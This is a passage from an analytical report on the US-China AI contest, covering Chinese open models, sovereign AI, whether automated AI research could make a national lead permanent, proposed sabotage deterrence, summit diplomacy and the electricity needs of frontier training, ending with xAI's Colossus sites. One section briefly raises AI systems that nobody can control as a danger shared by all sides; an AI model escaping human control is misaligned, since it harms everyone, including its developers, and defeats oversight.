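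Download figures overstate how much the United States loses when companies adopt Chinese models. Amazon and Microsoft both offer DeepSeek's models on their clouds and charge for the computing. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. OpenAI and Anthropic lose some sales or have to lower their prices, but other American companies gain.

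### Countries that use both or build their own

Governments that worry about this dependence talk about sovereign AI. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, define it as a country's ability to govern important AI systems under its own law while keeping enough control over data, computing, models and safety. They count more than $200 billion in commitments between 2024 and 2026 across the Global South, which they define as countries outside the established centres of technological power, including the Gulf states. Announcements of this size often overstate what gets built, and much of the money would go to Nvidia and other American suppliers.

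Cruzes distinguishes legal sovereignty, which comes from ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the ability to keep a system running. A ministry might own a data centre and everything stored in it but need a foreign company to repair the equipment. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios tried to answer this concern in India in February 2026, saying of American companies, "They build it; it’s yours." Buyers would own the infrastructure but still need American chips when the first ones wore out.

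Singapore uses both American and Chinese AI. AI Singapore, a national research programme, had based its language model for Southeast Asia on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen, which was better at the region's languages. The chips in Singapore's data centres are still mostly American. India has bought or rented from a wider range of providers. Syed and colleagues count 34,381 AI chips spread over 14 cloud companies, so no single provider can stall India's national programme, though most of the chips come from Nvidia.

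Poorer countries have fewer choices. Bangladesh's AI policy calls for the government to buy chips centrally, but Syed and colleagues found nothing in it about where to put them. The country's power supply is unreliable, and more than a fifth of its land floods in an average year. They calculate that a cluster of 1,024 chips there would emit 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with 412 tonnes for the same work in Sweden. They recommend small models for such countries. Chinese and American developers both offer free models of suitable sizes.

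Under the American programme, a consortium can't include the Chinese model Qwen in its package, even if Qwen handles the buyer's language best. But the buyer can download Qwen and install it on the American servers as soon as they arrive.

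## The argument that automated AI research would make a lead permanent

In the earlier cases, the leader's position eventually wore away. Competitors learned to make German dyes and Japanese memory chips, and radio replaced British cables. The main reason for expecting AI to be different is that AI systems can help to build better AI systems, whereas a dye could not invent the next dye. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers applied the idea to countries and companies, in an argument with four steps:

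1. AI systems do a growing share of AI research.
2. Progress speeds up, because better systems do better research.
3. The leader has the best systems and speeds up most, so a lead of a few months widens.
4. The leader gains economic or military strength that no rival can undo.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this outcome a decisive strategic advantage in 2014. The researcher Tom Davidson makes the economic case for it in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which quotes Bostrom's definition of a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A country could fall well short of that standard and still, for decades, set the terms on which others use AI.

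Sceptics expect a transition more like the Industrial Revolution, in which growth is continuous, many projects share in it through trade and theft, and coalitions form against the leader. Kokotajlo (2019) summarised this case to answer it.

### How fast a lead widens

Suppose we measure capability by something that can double, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, and that it doubles every four months in both country A and country B. If A is six months ahead, it is one and a half doublings ahead, so its capability is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times B's. Two years later, both countries' capability has grown 64-fold, and A's is still about 2.8 times B's.

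Now suppose that automated research cuts A's doubling time to three months, while B's stays at four. In two years A doubles eight times and B six times, so A's lead grows by a factor of four, to about 11 times B's level. B would then need 14 months to reach the level A has already reached, instead of six.

But B can also copy, by reading A's papers, hiring its staff or training on its models' answers. Suppose copying closes a tenth of the gap, measured in doublings, each month. A's faster research widens the gap by a twelfth of a doubling a month (a third minus a quarter). The two effects cancel when the gap is 0.83 doublings, a factor of about 1.8.

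*A's capability as a multiple of B's*

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both double every 4 months | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| A doubles every 3 months | 2.8 | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| A doubles every 3 months, B also copies | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Copying about 6 percent of the gap each month would be enough to stop A's lead from widening. But if A's doubling time keeps falling, to two months and then to one, the gap outgrows any fixed rate of copying. The argument therefore holds only if each speedup leads to another, because a single jump in speed is not enough.

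### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic has published the most about automating its own research. In June 2026 it reported that its model Claude wrote about 80 percent of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September it said Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

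These findings are consistent. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of about 35 percent. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. At Anthropic, the slow part is now people checking the code that Claude writes.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate whether automated AI research would cause a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. Full automation would not guarantee this, contrary to what Good assumed, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

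Their calculation starts from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to the same level. They assume that efficiency and research effort, meaning the people and computing power used for research, have both tripled each year, so each tripling of efficiency has taken a tripling of effort. If the number of people and chips stayed fixed, better AI would have to supply the next tripling of effort to keep up the pace.

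Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. They estimate that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. Those seven points would have to triple research productivity, or raise it by roughly 15 percent a point. From engineers' reports of working with AI, they put the real gain at about 9 percent a point, which makes research a little less than twice as productive over the seven points. More people and chips have to provide the rest.

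They add that the 9 percent has been rising, so a self-sustaining acceleration could come soon. The threshold is also uncertain. They list one estimate that efficiency is growing tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. Putting that number into their formula lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which AI would already have passed. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore have more than tripled, which would raise the threshold.

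The 9 percent figure is no more reliable, because it depends on how productive people think they are. Technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported about four times. By this calculation, AI research more likely than not still depends on growing inputs, but a different choice among published estimates reverses that conclusion.

### Experiments, chips and narrow progress

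An AI researcher that thinks faster still has to wait for its experiments to finish. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models and 90 percent for experiments. If good ideas are useless without chips to test them on, a thousand automated researchers sharing one cluster will spend most of their time waiting. More chips also need more electricity, and that need can slow the growth of computing power.

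Progress may also come in spurts if AI can improve some stages of training before others. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needed any computing power, training would be only twice as efficient, and progress would then stall until AI could improve the other stage.

AI will probably improve first at tasks where a computer can quickly check the results, such as making a program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. A company could pull far ahead in writing AI software without becoming much better at designing medicines or running factories. Its lead would then give its country less power than the first table suggests.

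The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic considers. In the first, progress levels off, perhaps because energy or chips run short. In the second, AI makes small companies enormously productive while people still choose the direction. In the third, AI improves itself without people. Anthropic thinks it is on the second path and considers a levelling off unlikely because it has seen no sign of one. But a shortage of chips or power might not show in test scores until it was already delaying the next model.

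### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson leaves military force aside and asks whether the leader in AI could come to dominate the world economy just by growing. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, the ratio stays the same. He expects this to change once AI and robots can do nearly all work, because a country can then use its output to build more workers, so its growth rate rises as its economy gets bigger.

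In his simple model, an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Suppose A's economy starts at size 2, growing at 10 percent a year, and B's starts at size 1, growing at 5 percent. After eight years A's has reached 10 and B's about 1.7, so A has gone from twice B's size to six times. A's economy would become infinite in year ten, so the model can apply only until land, materials or something else runs out.

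Davidson then weakens his own conclusion. Countries that trade grow as a bloc, so the United States, with a quarter of world output, would lose to the rest of the world if the other countries traded with one another. A leader needs more than half. He thinks AI could get the United States there, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent, he estimates. That figure makes sense if the eightfold increase applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

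A leader also needs things it can't make. The United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could do without Dutch lithography machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level, and thinks a leader could accept this if its economy would recover within a year or two.

Davidson takes copying more seriously. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first model trained to reason at length, made the method much easier for others to reproduce. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI systems would probably earn the most by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to stop competing American companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes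 that the leader could probably outgrow everyone else, but only with a "concerted and well-coordinated effort" to keep its technology from spreading.

American chip policy gives little reason to expect such an effort, since the government loosened its restrictions on Nvidia's sales to China twice in 2025. A bloc of allies would have to agree on far more painful restrictions and keep them in place for longer.

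Even a successful leader might not stay ahead permanently, because it would slow down as it neared the limits of what technology can do, and the others would catch up. Davidson answers that the leader could first claim resources nobody owns, above all the Sun's energy, of which less than a billionth reaches the Earth. The claim that the lead would be permanent depends on this step, which is the most speculative part of an essay he himself describes as speculative.

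### Leaks and slow factories

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks he overestimates how much rivals would copy the leader. Once AI systems have replaced the human researchers, a rival has nobody to bribe or hire away, and the commenter thinks it would be easy to stop AI systems from leaking. In that case, a head start of years, and perhaps of months, would be enough to keep even a small country ahead, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

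This would stop some kinds of copying but not all. A company that sells access to its models gives every customer samples of their work, and competitors can train on these. Open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by only a few months, have kept up partly in ways like this. The company could stop selling access, but it would then need another way to pay for its chips. However, similar models need not mean similar economies, as *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out. A country with more chips, robots and factories could gain much more from the same software.

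Factories take time to build, which may help the followers. Davidson considers a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machinery, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company doubled its machinery every month, it would overtake the rest of the world in nine months. He had estimated that soon after AI matched human workers, machinery would take about a year to double, although he later thought faster growth more plausible. At one doubling a year, the company would need almost nine years. If software stopped improving in the meantime, competitors could obtain equally good AI before the company had built most of its factories.

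### Rivals that act first

Competitors who believed the argument would act before knowing whether it was right. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predicted that a state that sought AI dominance would face sabotage. A rival could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it could deter every state from seeking dominance.

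Critics, including researchers at the RAND Corporation, doubted the comparison between sabotage and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that nobody could miss. Sabotage would have to come before the danger was plain, so a government would have to judge how close a rival's project was to success with little information. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Sabotage might also only delay a project, or start the war it was meant to prevent.

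If the paper is right, no country can safely turn a lead into domination. Its critics think an attack is less likely to work, but even if they are right, a frightened government might still try one. Either way, the leader can't assume that its rivals will do nothing for two years while its lead grows from a factor of 2.8 to 11.

### A danger that both sides share

The argument so far depends on the leader controlling its own AI. If automated research produces systems that nobody can control, everyone loses, including the leader. Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity staying in control of a system 1,000 times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

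In the zero-sum example from the start of the report, a country that builds AI alone gains 2 and the other loses 2. Suppose each country that builds AI also creates a risk of disaster that lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5.

*A contest for superiority with a shared danger*

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −3.5, +0.5 |
| **A builds** | +0.5, −3.5 | −3, −3 |

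Each country still does better by building, whatever the other does. But if both build, each ends up at −3, whereas each would get 0 if both held back. The contest is no longer zero-sum, because an agreement to hold back would help both. A promise alone won't work because each side gains by breaking it, so each needs a way to check on the other. If the risk lowered each country's payoff by more than 2, both would hold back even without an agreement.

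This is roughly the position Anthropic has taken. In its June essay it called for a verifiable way to slow or pause the development of frontier models worldwide. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, the one measure it could take alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same commitment, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

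Followers have reason to distrust such proposals from a leader. If both sides doubled their capability every eight months instead of every four, A would still be 2.8 times as capable as B, and B's lag would grow from six months to twelve. China might therefore see an equal slowdown as a way to preserve the American lead. It might still agree if it thought the danger was large enough, or if the deal also gave it something, such as chips.

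### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss the shared danger, but not to limit what either builds. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, quotes both official statements. The statements differ mainly in the name of the talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council calls the AI Dialogue.

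On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted their dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. Preventing them could matter a good deal if either government was considering sabotage, because an accident in one country's AI project might look like an attack by the other.

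Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that the written statements from the meeting do not mention this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would check compliance. The understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

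Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change, because he had argued that regulation would help China win. At the Shenzhen summit he had still said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

Bessent does not think the talks change the contest. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead, calling that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers were already using. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government restricted Chinese companies' access to chips abroad. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and their trade truce expires on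 10 January 2027.

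## The electricity needed to train and run a frontier model

If AI systems take over more of the research that improves them, developers will want to run more chips. Nvidia rates its B200 chip at 1,000 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and every chip needs other equipment that also uses electricity. The server contains ordinary processors, storage and fast links between chips. Switches pass data between servers, and pumps, fans and chillers remove the heat.

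### From the chip to the site

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a data centre for frontier models running at full capacity needs 2.44 times as much power as its graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells. The rest of the server raises the power needed to 1.53 times that of the GPUs, other computing equipment multiplies this by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4.

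*Power needed at peak for each 1,000-watt GPU (shares rounded)*

| Equipment | Power (watts) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 1,000 | 41% |
| Rest of the server | 530 | 22% |
| Network switches and other computing equipment | 214 | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 698 | 29% |
| **Whole site** | **2,442** | **100%** |

Epoch AI based these factors largely on Nvidia's specifications for one recent system, so real sites will differ. Cooling varies most, because some chillers are twice as efficient as others.

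The computing equipment uses 1,744 of the 2,442 watts, and this share is called IT power. A site with 1 GW of IT power therefore needs up to 1.4 GW in total. Some companies and databases report IT power and others report total power, so two identical sites can appear to differ by 40 percent.

Training makes the load unsteady because thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), the load from AI servers can repeatedly swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. At a site with 1 GW of servers, that is like a medium-sized power station switching off and on. Operators use batteries to smooth these swings. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

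### Why training power keeps doubling

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in early 2023 on a cluster that drew 22 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt). Two years later, Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at a site with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. These figures come from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American energy research body, and Epoch AI. By its estimate, the power needed for the largest training runs has grown about 2.2-fold a year since 2018.

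Three trends combine to produce this growth. Developers have increased the computing that goes into a frontier model roughly fourfold each year, because larger runs have reliably produced better models. They have also let the runs go on longer, by about 26 percent a year, which spreads the work over more days and so needs fewer chips at once. Meanwhile the leading AI chips have done about 40 percent more calculations per watt each year. Dividing the growth in computing by the growth in the other two gives the growth in power:

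4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.40) = 2.27 times a year

The 40 percent estimate is based on only nine chips. Across a larger set of 47 chips, efficiency improved by 26 percent a year, which would raise the result to about 2.5. Nvidia's B200 does about 60 percent more calculations per watt than the H100, which came out two years earlier, so the company's latest improvement is closer to the slower rate. Efficiency gains have never come close to offsetting the growth in computing. Epoch AI finds that the power each chip draws has risen by only a few percent a year over the long run, so nearly all the extra demand for power comes from using more chips.

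Matching a frontier model later takes much less electricity than training it first. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling and chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, the energy needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. A model that took 150 MW to train would then take about 36 MW a year later and less than 9 MW after two years, over the same number of days. A developer that can't buy new chips would need about 17 MW after two years.

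DeepSeek's V3 roughly fits this pattern. It took around 3 MW to train, by EPRI's estimate, and matched or beat a model that Meta had trained with ten times as much computing. Electricity therefore limits a country that wants the best model first much more than one that will accept being a year or two behind.

### The forecast of 4 GW for one training run

EPRI and Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that the largest training runs would need 1 to 2 GW each by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's own account of the work gives a range of 4 to 16 GW for 2030. For comparison, the largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW.

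The forecasters assumed that computing would keep growing 4.2-fold a year and that hardware efficiency would improve by 33 to 52 percent. The higher rate depends on developers learning to train with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. The lower precision could double the calculations a chip does per watt. They expected training runs to lengthen by only 10 to 20 percent a year, because many already take more than 100 days and a developer that waits much longer may release a model that competitors have overtaken. Under these assumptions, power would grow by a factor of 4.2 ÷ (1.20 × 1.52), or 2.3, a year in the most favourable case and 4.2 ÷ (1.10 × 1.33), or 2.9, in the least favourable.

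Starting from 100 MW in 2025, the power drawn by a training run would reach about 5 GW in 2030 if it grew 2.2-fold a year, as it had in the past, and about 20 GW if it grew 2.9-fold a year.

EPRI acknowledges weaknesses in the method. The trends affect one another, so a developer with more efficient chips might train a bigger model instead of saving power. EPRI and Epoch AI also did not assess whether anyone could supply so much electricity. Money could run short too, since a gigawatt of AI data centre, including its chips, costs roughly $40 billion to $50 billion, and a 4 GW cluster would therefore cost $160 billion to $200 billion. EPRI thinks the growth in computing will almost certainly have to slow by the 2030s.

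### What has happened since

Many developers don't disclose enough for outsiders to work out how much power a training run uses, so the size of data centres is the best available check. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is a growth rate of about 2.3 times a year, almost exactly what EPRI found for training runs. But a site's capacity is an upper limit on the run it can host, because its owner may also use it for experiments and for serving customers.

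Construction plans also fit the forecast for 2028. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that the first phase of a Meta data centre should open in early 2028 with 1.7 GW. Announced capacity takes time to build, however. OpenAI planned a 1.2 GW data centre in Abilene, Texas, for 2026, but in April of that year Epoch AI estimated that 0.3 GW was operating there.

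The national forecast now looks too low. EPRI put American AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025 and thought it could pass 50 GW by 2030. A few months later Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW worldwide. If half of them were in the United States, as EPRI had assumed, American capacity was already around 15 GW. Part of the difference between 5 GW and 15 GW arises because Epoch AI counted chips that buyers had not yet installed. In July 2026 Ostrovsky, of Epoch AI, wrote that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continued, twice EPRI's figure. He put a single training run at 10 GW by then, in the middle of the original range.

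These are extrapolations, and agreement among them is weak evidence because the same research group had a hand in most of them.

### Power is cheap compared with chips

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days at a site that draws 1 GW the whole time. Over those 2,160 hours, the site uses 2.16 TWh. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs about $130 million.

If each H100-class chip needs 1.31 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the site can run about 760,000 of them. Renting them all for 90 days at $2.40 an hour each would cost about $4 billion. That price normally includes electricity, which makes up a little over 3 percent of it. If the chips averaged 40 percent of their top speed over the 90 days, they would do about six times as many calculations as xAI used for Grok 3.

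*A 90-day training run at a 1 GW site*

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1 GW × 2,160 hours | 2.16 TWh |
| Electricity bill | 2.16 million megawatt-hours × $60 | $130 million |
| Chips | 1 million kilowatts ÷ 1.31 | about 760,000 |
| Chip rental | 760,000 × 2,160 hours × $2.40 | about $4 billion |

The figure of 1.31 kilowatts per chip may be too low. xAI's site in Memphis needed about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, and the H100's 700 watts times Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.44 is 1.7 kilowatts. At 1.7 kilowatts per chip, a one-gigawatt site could run only about 590,000 chips, and electricity would come to just over 4 percent of the rent. The share is similar for a developer that owns its site. A cost of $40 billion to $50 billion, spread over five years, is $8 billion to $10 billion a year, and electricity at full power would add about $530 million a year, or 5 to 6 percent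 of the total.

The price of electricity would have to triple, to about $183 per megawatt-hour, before it made up a tenth of the rent in the example. A country that offered power at half price would save the developer $65 million on a $4 billion run, so cheap electricity is a modest attraction.

Getting 1 GW to one site is harder than paying for it. That is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the site needs it almost continuously for months. A new site may wait years for a grid connection, and an owner whose chips sit idle in the meantime loses much more than it would spend on electricity. Ostrovsky expects American supply to catch up, mainly because companies that can afford the chips can also afford to build power plants. He may well be right that they can afford it, but a plant can still be finished too late to affect a lead that lasts only months.

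### The electricity used to answer questions

Google said in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, and Sam Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot includes a share of the electricity used to develop the model, which the other two figures leave out. It is still less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds.

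Ten billion such questions a day, at a full watt-hour each, would use 3.65 TWh a year, less than 1 percent of what the world's data centres used in 2025. OpenAI said in mid-2025 that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours each, answering them took an average of 35 MW, less than a quarter of the capacity that xAI had for training Grok 3. Altman did not explain how he arrived at his figure, so the true load could have been higher.

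The IEA estimates that energy per task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, through better software as well as better chips. But people are also giving AI systems much heavier work. Generating video, reasoning at length or carrying out a task in many steps can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. If a billion of the 10 billion daily requests went to AI agents that used 100 watt-hours each, those agents would need 36.5 TWh a year, ten times as much as all the simple questions. A program can also keep working while nobody is waiting for it, so the number of people and the hours in their day no longer limit demand.

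In 2025 Epoch AI judged that AI companies divided their power about equally among training, experiments and inference. On that split, a company that trains on 1 GW needs about 2 GW more for experiments and inference. Inference's share has probably grown since then. The IEA reports that the main model providers tripled their active users and increased their revenue fivefold over a year.

EPRI doubts that inference will replace training as the main use of computing. A developer that serves many customers has more to gain from a better or more efficient model, so it has more reason to spend on training. A simplified calculation by Epoch AI researchers suggested that a company should spend roughly the same on training and inference.

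Inference is much easier than training to fit into existing electricity systems. Even a very large model fits in a few server racks, and each copy can answer requests independently. A company can therefore build ten 100 MW sites wherever power is available instead of one 1 GW site. If one site loses power, the others can take over some of its work. A country whose grid can't supply a giant training campus could still run AI for its own population if it could get the chips and a model.

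### Training one model at several sites

Training is harder to split up because the chips have to keep their copies of the model identical. In the usual method, groups of chips each work on different text and calculate how the model's parameters, its internal settings, should change. They then average their changes, update every copy and start the next step. Very fast connections make this exchange quick inside a data centre. If the chips are in different cities, the same data has to travel between them at every step.

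Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 trillion parameters across several sites. At two bytes per parameter, each site produces 4 terabytes of changes, or 32 trillion bits, at every step. If a step takes 20 seconds and the developer allows 2 seconds for each site to send its changes, the connection has to carry 16 trillion bits a second, which a modern pair of optical fibres can do. Distance adds little delay, because a signal in fibre covers 3,000 kilometres in about 15 thousandths of a second. Developers can also reduce the traffic by letting each site take many steps between exchanges, but this may make the model slightly worse.

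Some companies already split training across data centres. EPRI reports that developers have synchronised training between data centres 15 to 50 miles apart, and Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. In October 2025 Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI published a hypothetical design for a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

Divided evenly, that comes to more than 800 MW per site, so each site would still need as much power as a big power station produces. Splitting the run removes the need for one enormous site but doesn't reduce the total electricity. A fault at one site can also hold up the rest, and the developer has to secure a dozen campuses and the lines between them. Sevilla and Troynikov think developers will probably build single sites of several gigawatts before they turn to training over such distances.

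This work weakens the argument that electricity strictly limits frontier models. A large country with spare power in many places could combine it, as long as it had enough chips and fibre. A small country would gain less, because its total supply may be too low.

### World demand and the shortages besides power

The world's data centres, including those that run ordinary websites and company software, used about 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA found that this was 17 percent more than in 2024, and that consumption at sites built for AI grew by 50 percent. Earlier in 2026 it expected the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity demand. In November it raised its forecast to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), with AI sites responsible for about three quarters of the increase.

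Other organisations publish much higher totals than the IEA. Our World in Data compares the IEA's figures with ones based on S&P data and finds that cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out, probably explains almost two thirds of the gap. The rest probably comes from a difference in method, since S&P starts from the capacity of data centres and has to assume how much of it their owners use.

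Data centres use much less electricity than they would if they ran at full capacity all the time. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the IEA's November outlook, puts the world's data centre capacity at 120 GW and says the agency expects another 120 GW by 2030. Running 120 GW without a break would use 1,051 TWh a year, more than twice what data centres actually used in 2025. The IEA's numbers for 2030 are similar, with 240 GW of capacity using a little under half of its maximum. Owners fill new buildings gradually and keep some capacity in reserve. Adding up announced gigawatts therefore overstates how much electricity AI will use, even if companies build everything they have announced.

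The IEA also uses satellite images to track 93 large AI sites. Their capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026, and would reach about 50 GW if their owners finished them all. The average site would then have a little over 500 MW, far short of the 4 GW that EPRI expects one training run to need.

Electricity is only one of the things slowing construction. Asianet Newsable quotes the IEA as saying that shortages "particularly affect the supply of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment". In advanced packaging, a manufacturer such as TSMC joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory. This needs specialised factories, so a company may have finished processors that nobody can yet turn into working AI chips. In 2025, packaging capacity was one of the main limits on AI chip output.

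Memory then became scarcer. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and each generation of AI systems uses more of it. Analysts think manufacturers can supply enough memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. A new memory factory takes around two years to start production, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Until then, some developers could have a site with electricity but still be waiting for chips.

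## xAI's Colossus data centres and generating power on site

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI could get chips but not enough electricity. It had taken over a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, for a data centre called Colossus, and planned to install 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The grid connection could at first supply only 8 MW, enough for about 5,000 of them, so xAI brought in gas turbines on truck trailers to make its own electricity. A gas turbine works like a jet engine, except that the hot gas turns a generator instead of pushing an aircraft. Engineers call electricity generated on site behind-the-meter power, because it reaches the computers without passing through the utility's meter.

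xAI said the first 100,000 chips were running 122 days after work began, and that it doubled the number in another 92 days. The site had as many as 35 turbines, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center, whose count International Business Times' *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines* repeats. In May 2025 a new substation brought 150 MW from the grid. xAI had also installed large Tesla batteries of about the same capacity, which smooth the sudden swings of a training run. It kept some turbines for backup and took others away. In July 2025 Musk put the site, by then called Colossus 1, at 230,000 chips.

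xAI was then an exception. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres, wrote in 2025 that every other major AI cluster ran on grid power.

### A power station across the state line

The second site, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, a few hundred metres north of the Mississippi border. Its power station is across the border in Southaven, where an xAI affiliate bought a former Duke Energy site in July 2025. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) explains that this helps xAI because Mississippi, where the gas burns, decides on the air permit and let trailer-mounted turbines run without one for up to 12 months as "temporary" equipment.

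The number of turbines grew quickly. At least 27 were on site in April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, according to a lawsuit described below. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported 59, based on regulators' emails, in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. State regulators soon counted 69. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 MW by then.

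In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and ranked it the largest AI data centre in operation. The generators could therefore produce nearly twice what the site needed. An off-grid plant needs spare generators because it can't draw on the grid when one breaks down, and xAI was also preparing to expand. SpaceX, which bought xAI early in 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI, told investors the next phase would add at least 220,000 chips and over 400 MW.

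xAI owned the largest site but did not need all its computing power for its own models. In May 2026 it agreed to give Anthropic, a competitor, access to 300 MW at Colossus 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). Building quickly had given xAI a lead in computing capacity, and Anthropic, whose models sold better, was willing to pay for part of it.

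### Pollution and the courts

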